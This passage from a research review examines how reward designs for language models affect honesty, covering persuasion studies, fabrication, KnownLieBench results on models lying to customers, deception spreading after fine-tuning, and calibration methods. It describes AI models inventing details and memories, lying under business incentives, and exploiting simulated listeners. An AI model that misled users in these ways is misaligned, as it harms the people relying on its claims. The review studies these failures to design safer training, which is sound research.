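Most of the gains can't have come from lying. Llama's sales pitches won 5.9 points more often, but the share that misrepresented the product rose by only about 0.3 points. Even if every additional misrepresentation had turned a loss into a win, together they would explain only a small part of the improvement. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as "soft and flexible silicone", a material the product description didn't mention. The model may have learned to write more vividly and invented some details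 as a side effect.

People also chose the trained model's pitches over the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), which is close to the simulated result. This supports using simulated audiences to measure appeal. It doesn't show that people preferred the false pitches, since nearly all the pitches had no detected misrepresentation.

False content rose less consistently when El and Zou used a second simulated audience, described by age, income and similar traits instead of biographies. The trained models' gains were as large or larger with this audience. Misrepresentation in sales rose by 18% on average, but election disinformation didn't change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by 5.7%. El and Zou conclude that the effect depends on the audience and the kind of harm. They add that real users, who can draw on outside knowledge, might penalize fabrications.

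The low rates are also hard to measure. For each kind of harm, the researchers checked GPT-4o's labels by hand on ten messages it had flagged and ten it hadn't. Twenty messages are too few to rule out an error rate of a few percent, which would be larger than most of the changes in the table. The repeated increases across models and tasks are better evidence than any single percentage.

### Persuading real people

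*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of people. Almost 77,000 UK adults took part, most of them discussing a political issue with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers measured persuasion against a control group that had no such conversation. A model with web search then rated the accuracy of more than 466,000 factual claims, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

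One method resembled a belief-shift reward. The researchers trained a reward model on about 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the reward model chose one. Selecting replies this way doesn't change the persuading model, so it applies much less pressure than reinforcement learning. For comparison, the researchers also trained models to imitate about 9,000 persuasive conversations.

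| Comparison | Change in persuasion | Change in share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama models, with and without the reward model | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Llama models, with and without imitation training | +0.3 points (not significant) | +4.9 points |
| GPT-4o from March 2025, compared with August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |

Choosing replies for their effect on opinion made the Llama models more persuasive and slightly less accurate. The larger drop in accuracy between the two versions of GPT-4o can't be attributed to a reward for persuasion or approval, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed everything it changed in training.

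The prompt asking models to use plenty of facts and evidence was the most persuasive of the eight, but it also made the best persuaders less accurate. With this prompt, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. With other prompts, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. In the conversations identified as most persuasive by the researchers' analysis, opinions moved by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. These conversations contained about 22 claims each, nearly 30% of them inaccurate, while the average conversation contained between five and six, with 16% inaccurate. That works out to six or seven inaccurate claims in each of the most persuasive conversations, compared with about one in the average conversation.

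Yet the inaccuracy itself doesn't seem to have made the models more persuasive. After accounting for the total number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that a larger number of inaccurate claims increased persuasion. They also told one model to use fabricated information, which didn't make it significantly more persuasive. That test was weak, since the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Still, both results suggest that people responded to the amount of apparent evidence, and that models made more errors when they produced more of it.

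The political study suggests that accuracy can fall even when false beliefs are rewarded no more than accurate ones, unlike in the courtroom, where an invented confession could win the case. If persuasive answers contain many claims and the reward ignores whether they are true, training gives the model no incentive to keep taking the care that true claims require. Penalizing falsehoods should reduce persuasion less in such cases than it did in the courtroom.

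Training models to persuade people doesn't always work. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues. They started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on conspiracy websites, which stopped it from refusing to write persuasively. Further training on persuasive arguments increased its effect on opinions by a modest 0.30 standard deviations. A final stage trained the model to prefer arguments that had changed more minds, but this added only 0.03 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

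Dalmiere and colleagues found that imitation helped and training on preferences didn't, while Hackenburg and colleagues found that imitation didn't help and selecting replies did. The studies differ in too many ways to tell why they disagree, including the training data and whether people read a text or had a conversation. Together they suggest that the courtroom results overstate how easily a small model can learn to change people's opinions.

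People may still be poor at resisting false advice once they receive it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants answer questions about science, logic and probability, and then discuss five of them with an assistant. Some assistants always argued for the right answer and some always for the wrong one. Those arguing for the right answer had an advantage only when participants were already very confident in their own answer. The questions were deliberately difficult (participants averaged 47% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%), so the truth may have a larger advantage on ordinary questions.

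Participants who never learned the right answers followed the consistently wrong assistant 48% of the time and the consistently right one 38% of the time. Jones and colleagues treat the two assistants as equally persuasive. When participants saw the right answer after each conversation, they followed the wrong assistant 21% of the time and the right one 67% of the time. A reward for belief change over a series of conversations could therefore favour honesty, but only if people found out in time that an assistant had misled them.

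## Whether accuracy training also teaches how to mislead

An accuracy reward would have given the courtroom prosecutor no reason to invent a confession, because wrongly convincing the juror would have lowered its score. But a proper scoring rule removes the incentive to mislead only if the answer key is right and the simulated listener understands text as people do. Even a model that is never rewarded for misleading people might learn how to do it.

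### When an accuracy reward pays for false beliefs

The numbers in this part are illustrations, not measurements.

Suppose the people who write the answer key share a misconception. The model gives the mistaken claim a credence of 0.05, but it has learned that the key marks such claims as true 90% of the time. Training compares the listener's belief with the key, so expected squared error is lowest, at 0.09, when the listener's credence is 0.9. If the listener instead shares the model's credence of 0.05, the expected error is 0.81. The model therefore scores best by passing on a claim it doesn't believe. The same problem arises with the reporter that says what people watching the vault would conclude.

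Random mistakes in the answer key do less harm. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, the model scores best by leaving listeners with a credence of 0.1 + 0.8q, where q is its own credence, so a model that is 95% sure learns to leave listeners 86% sure. Real answer keys contain some errors of this kind. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched a listed phrasing, so a right answer in other words would have counted as wrong. Developers could train only on questions whose answers are beyond doubt, but the model would then get no practice on the doubtful ones.

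A simulated listener that interprets text differently from people causes a separate problem. Suppose a model assigns a claim a probability of 0.7 and can write either "I'm sure" or "I think so".

| Wording | Simulated reader's credence | Expected error in training | Real readers' credence | Expected error with real readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sure" | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| "I think so" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.21 |

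Because the simulated reader takes strong wording less seriously than people do, training favours "I'm sure", which leaves real readers overconfident, and the training score doesn't show this. If the simulated reader took strong wording more seriously than people do, the model would learn to understate instead. So unlike an approval reward, this mismatch doesn't always favour exaggeration.

The instructions for LACIE's simulated listener gave two examples, an answer that was "100% sure" and a random guess, so the listener had little guidance about intermediate levels of confidence. The test with human listeners is therefore important evidence that the model hadn't merely learned to suit the simulated one.

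Yes-or-no scoring can also bring back the incentive to exaggerate. LACIE ranks its four outcomes without giving them points, but suppose they earn points in the same order: 1 if the listener accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one, 0 for rejecting a right answer and −1 for accepting a wrong one. A model with credence q in its answer can then expect

- q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 if the listener accepts
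- 1 − q if the listener rejects

Acceptance brings a higher expected reward than rejection when the model's credence, q, is above 2/3. (LACIE's cutoff of 0.66 for the listener's probability of accepting is close to this only by coincidence.) At a credence of 0.7, the expected reward is 0.4 for acceptance and 0.3 for rejection, so the model does best by expressing whatever level of confidence is most likely to win acceptance. If 60% of listeners accept "about 70%" and 98% accept a version that sounds certain, the honest wording averages 0.36 and the certain-sounding version about 0.40. At a credence of 0.6, rejection brings the higher reward, so the model does best by sounding more doubtful than it is.

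The switching point depends on how many points each outcome earns, but with this ranking it is always above 0.5. It is about 0.57 under the scheme that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues showed their human participants, which deducted half a point for rejecting a right answer. Scoring the listener's probability with the squared error or the log score removes this problem, but it doesn't correct a wrong answer key or a simulated reader that models people inaccurately.

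### True beliefs reached by false evidence

Even with a perfect answer key and a perfect listener, an accuracy reward depends only on what the listener ends up believing, regardless of how they came to believe it. In Band and colleagues' experiment, for example, a paragraph that convinced the reader of the right answer with invented evidence would have scored as well as one that used real evidence.

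Suppose the model in the earlier anecdote example is 95% sure which film featured the song. A plain answer leaves the listener 80% sure, with an expected squared-error penalty of 0.07. If the model adds an invented memory of hearing the song at the cinema, the listener becomes 95% sure and the expected penalty falls by about a third, to 0.0475.

Language models do make up reasons for their confidence. Asked when the attack on Pearl Harbor took place and instructed to explain why it believed its answer, the original Mistral-7B correctly answered December and said it was confident because it remembered reading about the event in school. The simulated listener had to judge the phrasing alone, so it had no basis for rejecting a made-up explanation. After LACIE training, the model gave more details with its correct answers, but the researchers' count doesn't separate true details from invented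 ones.

The same gap exists for pressure. If a stubborn listener rejects a true claim, training for accuracy rewards the model for badgering them into accepting it. One of the courtroom prosecutors that Wei and colleagues trained used the phrase "I urge you to update your belief", which would have earned just as much reward in support of a correct verdict.

A model that learns to support true answers with invented memories is also practising a technique that works equally well for false ones.

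### The argument from capability

What a model learns about its listeners in order to inform them could also help it mislead them, even if accuracy training never rewards it for causing a false belief. It could do this without an explicit theory of its listeners. Even if training taught it only which words suit each level of its own confidence, it could make a listener 95% confident in a claim it is only 60% sure of by writing what it would normally write when 95% sure.

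Accuracy training may also make people easier to mislead, because it gives them good reason to trust the model. Suppose a model's confident answers are right 60% of the time before training and 95% of the time afterwards. A reader who keeps track should raise their credence in a confident answer from 0.6 to 0.95, so a confident falsehood does more damage after training, though it is rarer.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) offers some evidence about trust. It introduces KnownLieBench, a test in which a model working for a company deals with a customer who is owed something, such as a refund to their card. A neutral question first checks that the model knows what the customer is owed. The model is then given either a business reason to withhold it or an outright instruction to lie.

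Among the 11 models that lied most, the customer's initial trust barely changed how often the models lied for business reasons (about 38% of the time). But the lies worked on about 58% of trusting customers and only about 18% of distrustful ones. The customers were simulated, and the gap is partly due to the researchers designing trusting customers to check claims less often.

What a speaker learns about one listener also seems to carry over to others. Liu and colleagues found that their persuasion training still worked on listener models not used in training. LACIE's benefits likewise carried over from a simulated listener to people. This helps accuracy training, but it also means a skill learned for honest purposes wouldn't be confined to the training set-up.

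Research on theory of mind, the ability to understand what other people believe and want, offers a parallel. *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (2015) describes an experiment with three-year-olds who had been unable to lie. After lessons about mental states, they began to deceive consistently, and the effect lasted more than a month. Other children, who had lessons about physical concepts, lied less.

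Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, studied 66 nine- and ten-year-olds who hadn't told a polite lie about a disappointing gift. After four weekly sessions discussing what characters in stories were thinking, children were more likely to tell such a lie than those who had discussed physical events. The researchers left out a story about a white lie to avoid teaching the behaviour directly, but kept stories about persuasion and double bluff. The effect had faded six months later.

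In both experiments, the children already had a reason to lie. The younger ones could win a sticker by misleading an adult about where it was, and the older ones could spare someone's feelings. The training seems to have given them an ability they then used. But the parallel with language models is loose. Gao and colleagues cite two reviews that found only small links between theory of mind and lying, and a language model trained on millions of human conversations starts with far more information about deception than a three-year-old has.

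### What models can do without this training

The main reply to the capability argument is that accuracy training may add little if a model can already mislead people.

In *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023) studied teacher models that explained reasoning problems to student models. The teacher saw a few examples of how a student answered with and without help, and used them to predict where an explanation would help most. In another test, the teacher saw explanations that had corrected the student's mistakes and wrote new ones to suit that student. These explanations helped more than ones that weren't tailored to the student.

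The researchers also tested teachers that were trying to mislead, and the teachers' explanations reduced the student's accuracy to chance. These teachers had learned about their students from examples in a prompt, with no training on listeners' beliefs. But the student was easy to mislead because it based its answers directly on the explanations. The result shows that models could mislead a trusting listener years ago, though they may still have had more to learn about misleading a careful one.

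A model's ability to mislead doesn't determine how often it does so. The 18 models in KnownLieBench lied an average of about 25% of the time when they had a business incentive and 69% when they were instructed to lie. With distrustful customers, Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 9% to 88%. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 almost never lied in either condition, although they correctly identified what customers were owed whenever something was owed. They were among the most capable models tested, so they probably could have lied well.

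In Wei and colleagues' courtroom game, too, prosecutors that had learned to recognize fabrications kept using misaligned strategies while the reward still favoured persuasion. The researchers had included real evidence with one detail changed and true evidence in new words in the training, so that the model couldn't rely on length or style to spot fabrications.

This supports the accuracy position in one respect, because a model that knows how to mislead needn't do so when honesty earns more reward. But it also means that a developer can't rely on the model's knowledge of what is false to keep it honest once the reward changes.

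### Did honesty training make lies more effective?

KnownLieBench also includes an experiment in which the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on its own customer-service dialogues, selected using one of two rewards. The first reward depended on whether the customer got what they were owed, and the second on whether a judge model had found a lie. For each reward, the researchers trained some versions to imitate the best-scoring dialogues and others with direct preference optimization, the method used in LACIE. They also reversed the rewards, so that the first favoured the company and the second favoured lying.

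The table shows how often the model lied when it had a business incentive, and how often its lies succeeded in dialogues without one.

| What the training favoured | Method | Lied under incentive, before → after | Lies that succeeded without an incentive, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer gets what they are owed | Imitation | 51% → 40% (significant) | 48% → 62% |
| Customer gets what they are owed | Preferences | 51% → 45% | 48% → 16% (significant) |
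| Dialogues without lies | Imitation | 47% → 45% | 41% → 76% (significant) |
| Dialogues without lies | Preferences | 47% → 46% | 41% → 35% |
| Dialogues with lies | Imitation | 47% → 52% | 41% → 77% (significant) |

The third row is weaker support for the capability argument than it first appears. Training a model on honest dialogues made its lies much more successful without making it lie less, but training on dishonest dialogues had almost the same effect. The paper therefore attributes the rise to imitating this set of dialogues rather than to the direction of the reward. Imitation might, for instance, have made the model sound more like a competent agent.

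The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of 11 to 62 points for the third row's increase. Other models in the benchmark lied in at most about 2% of dialogues without an incentive, so the success rates may be based on few lies. The proportion of lies that customers detected under an incentive didn't clearly change in any version. None of these rewards measured what the customer believed, so the experiment can't show what a listener-based accuracy reward would do. It does show that counting lies isn't enough, because lies can become more effective without becoming more frequent.

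### Whether dishonesty spreads between tasks

Accuracy training would be riskier if small amounts of rewarded dishonesty changed a model's behaviour everywhere. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on correct or incorrect answers in one subject, then measuring its honesty in unrelated situations.

One test compares what a model says in a neutral setting with what it says under pressure, such as when it has to sell a product it knows is harmful. On questions about facts, models trained on wrong mathematics scored 34 for honesty, and those trained on correct mathematics scored 57. For models trained on wrong and correct medical answers, the scores were 38 and 55. But on the disinformation part of the test, models trained on wrong mathematics scored higher than those trained on correct mathematics.

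A second test measures how often a model's final answer contradicts its own reasoning and beliefs. The original model did this 26.9% of the time.

| Subject of training | Correct answers | Subtly wrong answers | Severely wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 24.7% | 31.6% | 26.8% |
| Mathematics | 24.0% | 24.3% | 31.1% |
| Medicine | 22.2% | 29.4% | 34.5% |

Models trained on wrong answers were generally more deceptive than models trained on correct ones, though training on severely wrong code did not change the rate of deception. Training on correct answers lowered the rate slightly in all three subjects, which is the expected result under the accuracy position if honest habits also spread.

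Hu and colleagues then mixed wrong medical answers into ordinary training data. With just 1% wrong answers, honesty under pressure fell by 25% in Qwen2.5 7B and 8% in Llama. On the second test, Llama showed no clear rise in deception until 30% of the answers were wrong, and at 50% its deception was close to normal again. General ability didn't fall consistently, so standard capability tests wouldn't have revealed the change.

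They also trained Llama on ratings from simulated therapy users, some of whom approved of harmful answers. When 10% of users did so, deception on the second test was 30.5%, compared with 27.9% when none did. Judging from the published percentages, this test has at most about 180 scenarios, so the difference is at most about five scenarios. At 20% the rate was 28.8%. Imitation training produced a larger rise only when at least half of the users approved of harmful answers.

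*"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) found that fine-tuning models towards narcissism, psychopathy or Machiavellianism also made them more deceptive in a separate task. The share of opportunities in which they told deceptive lies rose from about 34% to 48%, while their honesty in situations where it helped others fell only from about 80% to 77%.

These experiments make errors in the answer key more worrying, since rewarding false statements on a few questions might affect honesty on others. They are less relevant to the capability argument, because the models learned from wrong answers or unpleasant behaviour, whereas an accuracy reward with a correct key would penalize false beliefs.

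Good behaviour in one task doesn't reliably predict good behaviour in another. *DecepEval* (2026) gave nine models inducements to deceive in several kinds of work. With inducements, DeepSeek V4 Pro deceived in 81% of tool-use cases and 22% of coding cases, while Claude Sonnet 5 deceived in 36% of tool-use cases and 68% of coding cases. So a speaker that has learned to give well-calibrated trivia answers might still mislead a customer when a sale depends on it.

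### The missing experiment

There seems to be no published test of whether training a model on an accuracy reward makes it better at misleading people. Stengel-Eskin et al. and Band et al. measured how well their models informed listeners, but didn't ask the models to deceive anyone or retrain them to do so.

Such a test could start with several copies of one model and train them on the same questions with different rewards:

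- a proper score on the listener's belief
- a proper score on the confidence the model states, with no listener involved
- correctness alone
- belief shift towards an assigned answer, true or false

Researchers would then ask each copy and the untrained original to convince new listeners of wrong answers. The listeners should include people, and the topics should go beyond those used in training. The main comparison would be between the copy trained on listeners' beliefs and the copy trained on stated confidence, because both learn to be calibrated but only the first learns from how listeners respond.

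The test would have to count refusals separately from failed attempts to deceive, because a copy that refuses to lie nine times out of ten may still be the most convincing when it does lie. Researchers would also need to vary what listeners know about the model's record, to tell whether the model had become more skilled or listeners had merely come to trust it more. Detecting a rise in successful deception from 50% to 60% would take nearly 400 independent attempts per copy, several times the number of answers compared in LACIE's human test.

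A second stage would retrain every copy with a belief-shift reward and count how many steps each needed to reach the same level of persuasion. Accuracy training might leave a model no better at misleading people on request but much quicker to learn how. In that case the danger would come mainly from later training, including training by other people if the developer had released the model's weights.

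## Ways to inform listeners without rewarding persuasion

One way to compare training designs is to ask whether the reward can ever rise because the listener has become more wrong, or because bad evidence has moved them. Both can happen when the reward depends on the listener's approval or on how far their beliefs shift. Rewarding the listener's accuracy, with a sound answer key and a realistic listener, never favors a false belief on average, but it can still reward a model for inventing a memory that makes someone confident in a correct answer. The surest way to rule out both problems is to leave the listener out of the reward.

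### Scoring only the stated probability

*Beyond Binary Rewards* trains a model to write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its own uncertainty and a confidence c between 0 and 1. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = y − (c − y)²

The first term pays for being right, and the second is the Brier penalty on the stated confidence. For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected reward is

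p − [p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²] = p² − (c − p)²

Whatever answer it gives, the model earns the highest average score by stating c = p, and that score is p². Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. In the diagnosis example, naming condition A and stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, while naming it and stating 95% earns 0.24. Naming a condition that has a 30% chance and stating 30% earns only 0.09.

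Without the first term, the model could name a condition it knows to be wrong, state a confidence of 0 and receive no penalty, while the honest 60% diagnosis would average −0.24. *Beyond Binary Rewards* warns that earlier methods, which rewarded calibration alone, left this loophole open.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions each require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other datasets.

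| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Scoring the model's stated confidence almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. On the other datasets the error fell by half, to 0.21, which is still large. A model with that error might claim 80% confidence in answers that are right 60% of the time. On unfamiliar questions, the trained model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers tended to add up to more than 1.

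The reward mattered more than the written analysis. The model trained only for correctness still had a calibration error of 0.34 on HotpotQA when the researchers asked it to analyse its uncertainty, while the model trained on both terms had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis. A separate model that predicted whether the first model's answers were right did nearly as well, with errors of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 elsewhere, but developers would have to run two large models.

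*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) relates this reward to users' decisions. Suppose a user acts on an answer only if its stated confidence is at least t. The user scores 1 − t for acting on a right answer, −t for acting on a wrong one and 0 for not acting. R is exactly twice the average of this score over all values of t from 0 to 1. In the diagnosis example, a patient with t = 0.7 who acts on an exaggerated "95%" loses 0.1 on average.

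Other papers change how the model produces its confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning, and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reads confidence from a separate channel instead of the text. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trains models to reason about a distribution over answers, which would suit a diagnosis with several candidates. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026), a preregistered study of commercial models, found that they were still overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, although they were underconfident on the easiest ones.

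None of these rewards covers the prose around the number, which matters if the developer also rewards approval. Suppose approval equals the patient's credence and has a weight of 0.1. Claiming 95% would gain 0.035 in approval but lose 0.12 in calibration, so exaggerating the number would lower the total reward. A persuasive paragraph that brought the patient's credence to 95% without changing the stated number would gain the same 0.035 and lose no calibration reward.

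### Choosing words from a fixed table

Many answers don't include percentages, and readers may prefer words. A developer can train the model to estimate its credence in a claim, then put that credence into words using a table that matches phrases to the probabilities people take them to mean. The data about people go into the table before training starts, so training doesn't reward the model for changing anyone's mind.

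Steyvers and colleagues tested the idea behind this with 179 people. The researchers worded each answer with one of three levels of confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") and at one of three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the briefest versions gave only the answer and the statement of confidence, in about nine words. People were more confident in answers that were worded more confidently, and length also had the effect described earlier.

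The researchers then kept only the responses where the hedge matched the model's internal confidence. For all three models tested, people's confidence in this subset was better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. They selected these responses afterwards from existing data, so nobody used a system whose hedges always matched its confidence.

Better-calibrated confidence didn't help people answer the multiple-choice questions more accurately. Across those experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps most when the listener can get more information, as when a patient can ask for another test.

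In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) trained a model to hedge its answers according to how consistent they were. They sampled ten answers to each question and, for a given answer, measured the share of the other samples that were consistent with it. They used a table based on studies of human readers to convert this share into a hedge: "possible" for 0.40 to 0.55, "likely" for 0.55 to 0.70, "quite likely" for 0.70 to 0.80, up to "certain" above 0.90. Another model worked the hedge into the sentence, and the researchers trained the original model to imitate the results.

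In the diagnosis example, if 60% of the other samples agree on condition A, the model learns to write that the patient "likely" has it. The training data came from the model's own answers, without an answer key. Generating the data took 15 hours and training took about 2.5 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip.

The researchers scored how well the hedges matched the model's confidence, where 0.5 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. On PopQA, a set of difficult factual questions, the score for OLMo 2 13B, an open-weight model, rose from 0.52 to 0.78. The original model scored only 0.58 when asked to express uncertainty. Accuracy on three sets of questions fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points.

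The method's weakness is how it estimates credence. A model that gives the same wrong diagnosis ten times out of ten will call it "certain". Eikema and colleagues accept this because they want the model to convey its own uncertainty faithfully, whether or not that uncertainty is justified. A developer who wants listeners to have well-founded confidence could take the credence from a model trained with the reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards* and use the table only for the wording. Training that model would again require an answer key.

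### How people read the phrases

The table also has to match its readers. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined earlier studies into a list of 115 phrases, with an average of 336 human ratings for each. These entries are candidates for a credence of 0.6:

| Phrase | Average probability people assign |
|---|---|
| Possible | 0.46 |
| I think it's | 0.63 |
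| Somewhat likely | 0.59 |
| Quite probable | 0.60 |
| Likely | 0.655 |
| Probable | 0.68 |

"Quite probable" ranks below "probable", perhaps because the figures come from different studies. A developer who copied the list without checking it would sometimes pick odd phrases.

"Likely" is accurate enough for the average reader, who takes it to mean a probability of 0.655. This raises the expected squared error only from 0.24 to 0.243. The larger problem is that readers interpret the word differently. In one of the older studies that Duan and colleagues used, the middle half of readings of "likely" ran from 0.55 to 0.85. A patient who reads it as 0.85 has an expected squared error of 0.30, and choosing a word by its average reading can't correct for this variation.

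The word "possible" is worse because people disagree about what it means. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compared 19 language models with a summary of 20 studies of human readers. People put "possible" at about 37% on average, but some took it to mean almost no chance and others about even odds. A developer could leave such words out of the table.

Context also changes what a phrase means. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews experiments in which people read the same expression as a higher probability when the event was more common and, with frequency held constant, when its consequences were more severe. A patient may therefore read "likely" as a different probability for a cold than for cancer. A single table matching phrases to probabilities won't fit both, so a medical model would do better to write "likely, about 60%".

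Language models can't yet replace people as the source of the table. In tests by Petridis and colleagues, models ranked the phrases in the same order as people did but generally assigned them higher probabilities, averaging about 51% for "possible". *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) rewrites answers using hedges from a lexicon that records a range of interpretations for each phrase, and a range is better than a single average. But a group of language models supplied those ranges, so the ranges may also be biased upward.

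Duan and colleagues also fitted a table to the models themselves by estimating how often each model is right when it uses a given word. The table helps a program interpret the model's hedges, but a patient does not see these values and will still read "likely" in the ordinary way. To inform people, the human readings should stay fixed and the model's choice of words should adapt to them.

Even a good table controls only the hedging word, so a model that writes "likely" can still follow it with 115 words of one-sided explanation. Developers could ask the model to include the strongest evidence against its answer, or limit explanations to what the reader needs, though a doctor may still want to check the reasoning.

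### Keeping simulated readers in training

A simulated reader can catch problems that a table misses, such as evasive answers, one-sided explanations and long passages that make many claims. A developer who keeps a simulated reader can make it safer in several ways.

The reader should stay frozen while the speaker trains. If both learn together, the reader may become more trusting, or the two may develop private meanings for certain phrases. The speaker can still learn a frozen reader's quirks, so developers should test the trained speaker on people, or at least on readers not used in training.

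Using several readers who interpret words differently makes these quirks harder to exploit and also rewards clear wording. If a speaker's credence is q, its average squared error across readers is

q(1 − q) + (average credence − q)² + variance of the readers' credences

Suppose one simulated reader takes "likely" to mean 0.55 and another takes it to mean 0.85, while both read "about 60%" as 0.6. For the diagnosis, "likely" has an average error of 0.2725, while "about 60%" has the lowest possible error, 0.24. Training with a single reader who took both wordings to mean 0.6 would have rewarded them equally. But the simulated readers need to vary in the ways that people do.

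Developers can also hide personal details about the reader from the model, such as the notes that Williams and colleagues' models used to pick out vulnerable users. An accuracy reward gives a model less reason to target anyone, but one patient may still be easier than another to convince with a made-up anecdote. Hiding the details makes it harder to tailor explanations, and doctors and patients need different ones. Readers could instead choose a level of detail, which reveals much less to the model about their weaknesses. This protection weakens in longer conversations because people reveal more about themselves.

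Accuracy rewards leave a gap for true beliefs that rest on bad evidence, which is where penalties on the means of persuasion are most useful. A penalty deters an invented claim if

penalty × chance of detection > what the claim gains

In the earlier anecdote example, the made-up memory reduced the expected squared error by 0.0225. A penalty of 0.3, which Wei and colleagues used in the courtroom, would deter it even if the detector caught only one made-up memory in 13.

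With a stubborn listener, a penalty of 0.3 can be too small even if every invention is detected. If the listener starts at 0.1 and only an invented memory will bring them to the model's own credence of 0.95, the model gains 0.72 by inventing one. Developers could raise the penalty or discard any training example that contains an invention, but filtering also has limits, as Williams and colleagues found with their booking assistant.

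In the diagnosis example, combining varied readers, a proper scoring rule and a penalty favours an answer of "about 60%" supported by real evidence. This is also the most complex of these designs, and the model would still learn to repeat any error in the answer key.

### Asking for feedback after the outcome

If there is no probability to score, developers can change when people give feedback. In Liang and colleagues' hindsight method, which produced the more honest shopping assistant described earlier, the evaluator rates the conversation after seeing its outcome.

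According to Liang and colleagues, immediate ratings cause trouble because a customer who has just finished talking to an assistant has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the assistant's claims shape that guess. In hindsight training, a simulated customer decides what to buy, and another model then simulates the result, such as whether the television has the required resolution. This result must not depend on what the assistant said, so developers can keep the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. The assistant then can't gain by misleading the simulator, though the simulator may still make mistakes on its own.

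To measure real benefit, the researchers scored a customer 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. The score for a suitable purchase was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. With Llama 2 7B, training on immediate ratings led to an average of −0.71, worse than if every customer had bought nothing. Hindsight training led to +0.18. The average was still +0.12 when the assistant's own small model simulated the outcomes instead of the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. In the test with 200 people, which used Llama 3 8B, the average was −0.16 with immediate ratings and +0.43 with hindsight training.

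The benefits extended somewhat beyond shopping, the only task the researchers trained the model on. On a set of tests for made-up information, Llama 3 8B scored 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after hindsight training.

Hindsight works only for consequences that people learn about. In the human study, only people who bought something learned whether it met their needs, so an assistant that wrongly talked a customer out of a good product would not be corrected. Liang and colleagues also tested a version that gives the simulated customer full information, but real users rarely have that.

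Late consequences cause a similar problem. The researchers show that, when comparing two courses of action, the error from ignoring everything after N steps is at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, stopping after 20 steps could distort the comparison by up to 1.1, while stopping after 50 could distort it by less than 0.05. The bound is reassuring only when developers can afford to wait, or to simulate, that long.

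The diagnosis example can use the same penalties as the earlier example of a reader who may decline to answer: 1 for treating the wrong condition, 0.3 for ordering another test and 0 for treating the right one. Acting on "95%" then leads to a higher average penalty than ordering the test, so feedback after the outcome favours the honest wording.

But hindsight feedback rewards good decisions, which don't always require accurate beliefs. Suppose the model's credence is 0.75, so treatment is the better choice. If a fifth of patients who hear "75%" still order the test, the average cost is 0.26. If the model says "95%" instead and everyone starts treatment, the average cost falls to 0.25. The exaggeration raises the reward by making patients' beliefs less accurate, even though it leaves them slightly better off on average. Some people would accept this from a doctor, but it takes the decision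 away from a patient who had good reasons to prefer the test. A proper score on the patient's credence would penalize the exaggeration.

### Excluding some routes to the reward

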